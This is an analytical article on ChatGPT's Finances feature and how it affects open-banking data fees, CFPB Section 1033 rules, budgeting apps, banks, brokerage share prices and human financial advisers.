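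JPMorgan's original price for Plaid, $300 million, is hard to justify by cost alone. The Kentucky court cited a CFPB estimate that banks would spend up to $47 million a year to comply with the 2024 rule. The court didn't specify whether that was for one bank or all of them, but either way the original price is more than six times as much. The estimate may leave out some costs, such as fraud, and Plaid may actually pay far less than $300 million. Without seeing the contract, outsiders can't tell whether JPMorgan is recovering its costs or making a profit.

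Justin Schardin, a financial policy analyst, expected JPMorgan's data fee agreement with Plaid to make other banks and aggregators more willing to accept paid access, according to Bloomberg's *JPMorgan-Plaid Data Fee Deal Shifts Open Banking Battlefield* (2025).

### What fees could mean for free users

OpenAI hasn't published what it pays Plaid. When Finances launched only for Pro subscribers, Dylan Lerner of Javelin Strategy suggested to American Banker that OpenAI might be trying to recover the cost of the data. A small fee per user would take little of the $100 or more that each Pro subscriber pays a month, but it would add up across millions of users who pay nothing.

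**The following example is hypothetical.** It assumes that the data costs OpenAI $0.50 a month for each user with a linked account. The user numbers are also invented.

| Group | Connected users | Data cost per year | Share of the subscription price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro preview | 50,000 | $300,000 | 0.5% of $100 a month |
| Plus | 1 million | $6 million | 2.5% of $20 a month |
| Free | 10 million | $60 million | No subscription |

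The $60 million would equal 6% of the $1 billion a year that OpenAI's ads were bringing in by the end of August. If the fee applied to each bank login instead of each user, and the average free user linked three banks, the cost would rise to $180 million.

Plaid may be paying JPMorgan's fee out of its own margin, since it said their agreement wouldn't change existing customers' contracts or prices. OpenAI wasn't yet offering Finances then, so its contract may have different terms. If Plaid passed on the cost, OpenAI could cover it from subscriptions or ads, limit the number of accounts that free users can link, or charge for the feature. It would also have a stronger reason to seek referral fees from lenders.

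OpenAI might save money by updating accounts less often. Suppose banks had to answer 60 requests per account each month for free, and each update counted as one request. Daily updates would use about 30 requests and cost nothing, while four updates a day would use about 120, and OpenAI would have to pay for 60 of them. Free users could end up with older balances than subscribers if OpenAI updated their accounts less often to avoid that charge.

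### Whether OpenAI could be an authorised third party

OpenAI could qualify for access to a customer's data under the 2024 rule, which doesn't require a financial licence or exclude AI companies. OpenAI would have to tell the customer which data it wanted and why, promise to follow limits on how it used the data, and get the customer's signed consent. It would need new consent every year.

The Kentucky court's reading of Section 1033 would probably exclude OpenAI. The law defines a consumer as an individual or an "agent, trustee, or representative" acting for one. Agents and trustees have a duty of loyalty, so the court thought Congress probably meant "representative" in a similar sense. OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT is not a fiduciary. Many budgeting apps would face the same problem. The CFPB estimated that more than 100 million consumers had used this kind of access by 2024.

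The CFPB seems unlikely to require a fiduciary relationship. Bloomberg's *CFPB Likely to Take Quicker Route in Revising Open Banking Rule* reported that people in the industry expected it not to. But if judges decide that the law itself requires one, the CFPB can't remove the requirement by writing a new rule.

If OpenAI failed to qualify, it would have no right to demand the data, but that wouldn't make Finances illegal. Banks could still agree to share the data through Plaid, and customers would keep the right to their own records. Someone whose bank cut off ChatGPT could download their transactions and upload the file to a chat, but they would have to do this again each time they wanted newer figures.

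### Limits on using the data for anything else

The 2024 rule would restrict OpenAI more than its privacy policy does. A company could collect, use and keep data only as "reasonably necessary" for the service the customer requested. Under the CFPB's *§ 1033.421 Third party obligations*, targeted advertising, cross-selling and the sale of data do not count as necessary for another service.

| Use of a customer's transactions | Under the 2024 rule |
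|---|---|
| Answering a question about restaurant spending | Allowed |
| Improving how Finances sorts transactions | Allowed if reasonably necessary |
| Training a general AI model | Doubtful, because the customer asked for help with money |
| Choosing a loan ad based on card debt | Not allowed as part of Finances |

The last two rows matter most for Free users, who see ads and have model training on by default. OpenAI could argue that training also improves Finances, since the same models answer questions about money. A regulator could reply that OpenAI doesn't need a customer's bank records to train a model that also writes emails and code. The rule doesn't settle that dispute, and the new proposal could loosen the limits.

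Until a rule takes effect, contracts may provide some protection. Agreements between banks and aggregators can cover security, audits and who pays when something goes wrong, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. A bank could also use one to ban AI training on its customers' data. But JPMorgan and Plaid haven't published their full agreement, so Chase customers can't check whether it includes such a ban. Plaid told American Banker that it shares data only for "specific, approved purposes", but didn't say whether those include training AI models.

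## Effects on budgeting apps, banks and human advisers

Finances has had little visible effect so far on budgeting apps, banks or human advisers. Monarch, the budgeting app with the best public data, grew about as fast in the first nine months of 2026 as it had in 2025. But that data ends just before OpenAI opened the feature to free users on 2 October. A free rival is a bigger threat to a paid app than one that costs at least $20 a month.

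### Two forecasts for budgeting apps

One forecast is that a free tool inside ChatGPT will raise a budgeting app's cost of winning each new customer. Suppose an app pays $5 for every click on its ads and one visitor in 20 subscribes, so each new customer costs $100. If half of the people who would have subscribed decide that ChatGPT is good enough, only one visitor in 40 subscribes and the cost doubles to $200.

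Monarch charges $99.99 a year, with discounts of up to 50% in the first year, according to *Monarch Money*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra. If Monarch spent $100 on advertising to gain a customer who paid $50 in the first year and $100 a year after that, it would recover the money at the customer's first renewal, or at the second if it had spent $200. These advertising figures are invented because budgeting apps don't publish theirs.

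The other forecast is that budgeting apps will survive alongside ChatGPT because most people want a dedicated product that prompts them. Someone who avoids thinking about their budget is unlikely to ask ChatGPT about it, but might respond to a notification on the 15th that they have spent most of the month's restaurant money.

The closure of Mint, a free budgeting app owned by Intuit, supports the first forecast. When Intuit announced in November 2023 that it would shut Mint down, the number of new users joining Monarch doubled immediately, and its subscriber base grew twentyfold over the next year. A free product had apparently kept many people from paying for one, and a new free product could do the same. However, hundreds of thousands of households chose to pay for Monarch even though Credit Karma and the wealth manager Empower still offered free money-tracking tools.

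### Monarch's growth in 2026

Monarch (2026) announced on 1 October that it had reached $100 million in annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions. Sacra estimates this figure at $30 million in 2024 and $60 million at the end of 2025. Revenue therefore doubled in 2025, then rose by 67% in about nine months, almost the same annual pace.

This is decent evidence that the paid version of Finances didn't hurt Monarch much. The two products' customers overlapped somewhat, because Monarch aims at fairly well-off households and ChatGPT subscribers already pay for software. The evidence can't settle the first forecast, though, because Monarch made its announcement one day before free users got access.

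Recurring revenue is also slow to reflect lost customers. Someone who bought a year of Monarch in March and switched to ChatGPT in July still counts until the following March. Customers who have spent hours writing rules and correcting categories have a reason to stay, so any damage should appear first among people who haven't yet chosen an app.

Part of the growth may come from a $199 plan called Plus, which Monarch introduced in April. If 60,000 customers had moved up from the $99.99 plan, they would have added about $6 million of the $40 million increase without any new subscribers. Monarch already had more than 1 million users and 500,000 paying subscribers in March, two months before OpenAI launched Finances, so those milestones can't measure the launch's effect.

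Monarch's best-known funding round came even earlier. It raised $75 million at a valuation of $850 million in May 2025, when investors had become less interested in American consumer finance startups, according to The Paypers' *Monarch secures USD 75 million in funding*. The valuation in a new round would better indicate how investors see the threat from ChatGPT.

There is less evidence about the other apps. YNAB costs $109 a year and Copilot Money $95, so about $100 is still the usual price for a paid budgeting app. By early December, no budgeting app was known to have closed or cut staff because of Finances. Hiro closed its app in April because its team was joining OpenAI. In August the advisory firm Edward Jones bought a minority stake in Quicken, a long-established maker of budgeting software (Kitces and Henry-Moreland, 2026, *Edward Jones takes minority stake in Quicken*), so at least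 one large financial firm still saw value in such software three months after the launch.

### What ChatGPT can replace

ChatGPT replaces the parts of a budgeting app that describe a person's money. It is weaker at keeping a household's records in order and can't act on what it finds. The table compares Finances with Monarch, and with Rocket Money where that app does more.

| Function | ChatGPT Finances | Budgeting apps |
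|---|---|---|
| Spending charts, bills and subscriptions | Yes | Yes |
| Questions in ordinary language | Yes | Yes, in Monarch |
| Shared household budget | Not among the features OpenAI lists | Monarch gives each partner a login and labels accounts as personal or shared |
| Rules for transactions | Can remember a correction made in a chat | Monarch can rename, hide or split matching transactions automatically |
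| Alerts | Weekly updates | Monarch has a weekly recap and savings suggestions |
| Manual accounts | The user describes them, and ChatGPT saves a memory | Monarch updates prices for manual holdings and values for homes and cars |
| Moving money | No | Rocket Money automates savings; Monarch doesn't yet |

The rules matter most to people who want accurate totals. A Monarch user can set the app to split every Costco bill between groceries, household goods and children's costs. Monarch also has a browser extension that sorts Amazon and Target orders by item. Without it, a $150 Amazon payment appears as a single charge, and the bank data doesn't show ChatGPT or a budgeting app whether it was for nappies or headphones.

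A single person who wants to review spending and find subscriptions to cancel would lose little by using ChatGPT instead of Monarch, but a couple with a shared budget, a rental property and three years of transaction rules would lose a lot. Rocket Money, which has more than 10 million members, is more exposed to competition from ChatGPT in one way, because ChatGPT is good at finding unwanted subscriptions. But Rocket Money can also cancel them and negotiate bills, while ChatGPT gives users a list or some talking points for calling the company themselves.

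### How the apps have responded

Budgeting apps are adding assistants that monitor accounts without being prompted. Rocket Money (2026) launched an AI agent called Rowan on 25 August to monitor customers' finances. Copilot followed in November with an assistant that works in the background, according to a sponsored MacStories article, *Copilot Money* (2026). In an update dated 2 November, Monarch's assistant began suggesting ways to save before users asked.

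OpenAI did not cause all of these changes. Monarch released a new AI assistant in December 2025, according to its *What's New*, and added forecasting a month before Finances came out. But the newer features suggest that the companies believe the second forecast and see prompting users as their advantage. That advantage may not last, since ChatGPT already sends weekly reports.

Monarch is also trying to work with the chatbots. On 21 October it released a connector that lets Claude, ChatGPT and other AI tools use a customer's Monarch data. One tester used it to compare their credit card perks with a year of transactions and find benefits they had missed. Customers can give the AI tool read-only access or also let it make changes in Monarch, according to Releasebot's *Monarch Release Notes*.

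For someone who likes both products, Monarch's connector is probably better than a direct bank connection, because ChatGPT gets transactions that Monarch's rules have already cleaned up. The connector is riskier for Monarch, because customers who ask all their questions in ChatGPT may open Monarch's app less often and start to wonder why they pay for it. It gives them a reason to keep paying only as long as Monarch's records are clearly better than those ChatGPT can get from Plaid.

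### Rival assistants and what they mean for Plaid

OpenAI soon had a competitor in Perplexity, an AI search company that had linked brokerage accounts in March 2026 and extended its Plaid connection to everyday accounts, cards and loans in May. EMARKETER's *Perplexity expands sources of personal financial data for AI analysis* describes the new data as part of Computer, a tool that splits a task among several AI agents. Computer can track debts, calculate net worth and build a dashboard.

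| Date in 2026 | Product | Financial data or payments |
|---|---|---|
| March | Perplexity Portfolio | Brokerage accounts through Plaid |
| May | Perplexity Computer | Current, savings, card and loan accounts through Plaid |
| 15 May | ChatGPT Finances | Bank, card, loan and investment accounts through Plaid |
| 8 September | Meta's Muse | Partnerships with Plaid and PayPal; can pay for purchases after approval |
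| 5 November | Claude's finance feature | Read-only account data through Plaid |

Claude's feature tracks spending but has fewer investment and credit functions than ChatGPT's, according to PYMNTS. Claude's data terms are stricter. PYMNTS also found that Claude's share of consumers using AI for money management had risen from 3% to 4%, while ChatGPT's was 15%. ChatGPT's main competition so far is probably the apps, spreadsheets and habits people already have, rather than another chatbot.

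Muse differs most from the others in the group because it is an agent built to carry out tasks. People downloaded it more than 902,000 times in its first six days (鲍, *Agent“重塑”服务业！Muse重燃“恐慌”，金融股“躺枪*). Meta also sells paid tiers (Moadel, 2026, *Meta Rises 6% as Muse AI Agent Arrives With Paid Subscription Tiers*). The downloads don't show how many people use Muse for their finances, since it also books restaurants and handles email. It is also unclear whether Muse uses Plaid to read transactions or mainly to help with payments.

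Plaid supplies all four AI companies, so it can benefit no matter which chatbot people prefer. If a Monarch customer also links their bank to ChatGPT, Plaid may serve two connections instead of one. Dylan Lerner of Javelin Strategy described Plaid to American Banker as a "safe shortcut" for AI companies that need verified financial data.

Plaid has been encouraging this demand. Its research in April found that more than half of Americans had used AI to manage their finances in the past year (Bacudo, 2026, *Plaid says AI is reshaping consumer finance expectations*). That is far above PYMNTS's figure for ChatGPT, probably because the surveys asked about different things. Plaid also has an interest in a high number.

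Plaid's new customers also bring risks. OpenAI and Meta are large enough to bargain hard over prices, while JPMorgan now charges Plaid for data. Monarch uses two aggregators besides Plaid, Finicity and MX, and lets customers switch if one connection is unreliable. An AI company could do the same. If people connect ChatGPT to Monarch instead of to their bank, ChatGPT doesn't need its own Plaid connection. Plaid hasn't published what it earns from AI companies, so its gain from Finances is unknown.

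### Whether banks could become infrastructure

Lerner made the best-known argument about banks on launch day. He said ChatGPT could now give personal financial advice and win "share of mind", which might reduce banks to "underlying financial infrastructure". In that case, banks would still hold deposits and process payments, but customers would take their questions and decisions to ChatGPT. He noted that basic banking was already becoming a commodity, and he expected banks that want to stand out through their advice to face intense new competition.

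Banks could lose deposits if ChatGPT points customers to accounts that pay more interest. If a customer keeps $10,000 in a current account that pays no interest, and ChatGPT suggests a savings account at another bank that pays 4%, the customer gains $400 a year by moving the money. The first bank loses a cheap deposit and perhaps the chance to sell that customer a mortgage later. RFI Global, a consultancy that surveys bank customers, sees the same danger in ChatGPT moving from giving general tips to listing suitable accounts.

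Finances can't open the new account, though, so the customer still has to do it, and many won't bother. Mastercard's *How AI and open finance are powering the next generation* found that people were most positive about AI that finds savings or better products and most sceptical about AI agents that open accounts. Lerner's argument would be much stronger if ChatGPT could move money as well as recommend where to put it.

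Some banks are building their own assistants. Revolut, a digital bank, developed one in-house for UK customers, according to EMARKETER's *AI is increasingly part of how consumers manage their finances*. JPMorgan charges aggregators for data. According to Cohen, the chief executive of Charles Schwab, a broker and bank, told reporters that the company is blocking "rogue AI agents" from client accounts. Blocking agents that log in as the customer doesn't necessarily affect an authorised, read-only connection through Plaid.

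RFI Global thinks banks can compete because they have lending histories that ChatGPT lacks, and because they can both advise customers and carry out their decisions. People in its surveys also prefer AI from a regulated provider. In Britain, 8% of adults in its research used AI for financial advice or support, while about 29% of bank customers were interested in AI-based financial services. RFI Global sells research to banks, so it has a reason to tell them they can still compete. EMARKETER warns that banks' advantage in trust may not last.

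A bank also has only part of a customer's financial data. It may have records of 15 years of mortgage payments but no data on a competitor's credit card, and ChatGPT can combine the two if the customer links both accounts. To match that, a bank would have to persuade customers to connect their other accounts to its own app. Banks' ability to carry out transactions looks like a stronger advantage than their data, at least while Finances remains read-only.

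### What moved bank and broker shares

Share prices are weak evidence about Finances, because the two big AI-related sell-offs in wealth management shares in 2026 followed other products.

The first fall in share prices came in February, when Altruist, a technology company that serves financial advisers, released a tax planning tool at $60 a month per user. Listed wealth management firms lost a combined $130 billion in market value within days, according to Los Angeles Business Journal's *AI Rewires Wealth Advice* (2026). *AI fears dog broker-dealer shares in 2026* (Kelly, 2026) reported that shares in LPL Financial, a large US brokerage and advisory firm, were down 21% for the year by 1 July. OpenAI had launched Finances by then, but that figure also includes the February fall.

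The second fall in share prices came on 22 September, two weeks after Meta launched Muse. Shares in LPL and Schwab each fell by more than 6% (Kelly, 2026, *Fear of Meta's Muse whacks share prices of financial advice firms*). JPMorgan fell 3.4%, Wells Fargo 3.9%, Bank of America 3% and Citigroup 2%.

Investors were worried about idle cash as well as advisers' fees. Devin Ryan, an analyst at Citizens, pointed out that agents could keep moving clients' spare cash to wherever it earns most, leaving less for brokers to profit from. This concern applies more to Muse and its successors than to Finances.

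Banks had other problems that month. Bank of America expected its trading revenue to be roughly flat from a year earlier, Wells Fargo expected slower growth, and interest rate movements were squeezing lending margins. AI is therefore a more plausible explanation for the brokers' larger falls than for the banks'. Even for brokers, a one-day fall reflects investors' fears and doesn't measure changes in customer behavior. In August, Vanguard agreed to buy Altruist for $4 billion, apparently because it saw an opportunity in the same technology.

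### Whether human advisers lose or gain work

There is no good evidence yet that Finances has taken clients from human advisers. Most of the surveys that suggest some people are replacing advisers with AI were done before the launch. In August 2025, Intuit Credit Karma surveyed about 1,000 US adults and found that two-thirds of those who had used generative AI had used it for financial planning. Many liked it as a judgement-free alternative to a professional. But advisers lose no business when people who would never have hired them use ChatGPT, and only about one adult in four uses an adviser.

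PYMNTS's *37 Percent of Power Users Make AI Their Primary Finance Tool* describes a similar trend in December 2025, five months before Finances existed. Among moderate AI users, the share who relied on AI platforms as their main tool for managing money doubled from 14% to 28% in one month. Habits rarely change that fast, so part of the jump may be survey noise. A rise in AI use after May could still be a continuation of the earlier trend.

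Some advisers say their work has changed rather than declined. Jeff Sarti, chief executive of Morton Wealth near Los Angeles, said in March that clients had begun bringing AI-generated suggestions to meetings. He found them "cookie-cutter" and too focused on the short term, and he spent time steering clients back to longer-term plans. Greg Wells, an adviser at EP Wealth, was more positive. He thought chatbots gave people better advice than they used to get from Google, and said that clients arrived with better questions.

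Shannon Reid of Osaic goes further and expects AI to make a human adviser "100 times more important", partly because clients will need help to judge what AI tells them. Intuit's survey gives her some support, since 52% of respondents said AI-generated advice had led them to a poor financial decision. But neither Reid nor the Los Angeles advisers gave figures for new clients or extra revenue, and all of them have a commercial interest in human advice. Evidence from people who already pay an adviser also can't show how many others decide not to hire one.

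ChatGPT might lower advisers' fees before it reduces their client numbers. An adviser who charges 1% a year earns $5,000 annually from a client with $500,000. A client who can get budgeting and basic planning from ChatGPT might ask to pay 0.8%, and the adviser would keep the client but earn $1,000 less a year. Average fees since 2023 don't point to a collapse, though most of that period came before Finances.

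AI also lowers advisers' costs. By June 2025, 56% of registered investment advisers were using generative AI, mainly to reduce paperwork, according to an ISS Market Intelligence survey. Anthropic has since launched a version of Claude for advisers with Schwab and other partners. Lower administrative costs could make smaller clients worth taking on, but probably not the smallest. A year's percentage fee on $5,000 wouldn't pay for ten minutes of an average adviser's time.

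Ayal Shmilovich, a managing partner at the advisory firm Gerber Kawasaki, says he has heard since 2010 that automated investment services and then trading apps would replace human advisers. He thinks people use such tools until they have enough money to want more help. If that pattern holds, ChatGPT users could come to advisers as better-prepared clients. If it doesn't, advisers won't see the loss for years, because the clients they lose will be people now in their twenties who never hire an adviser.
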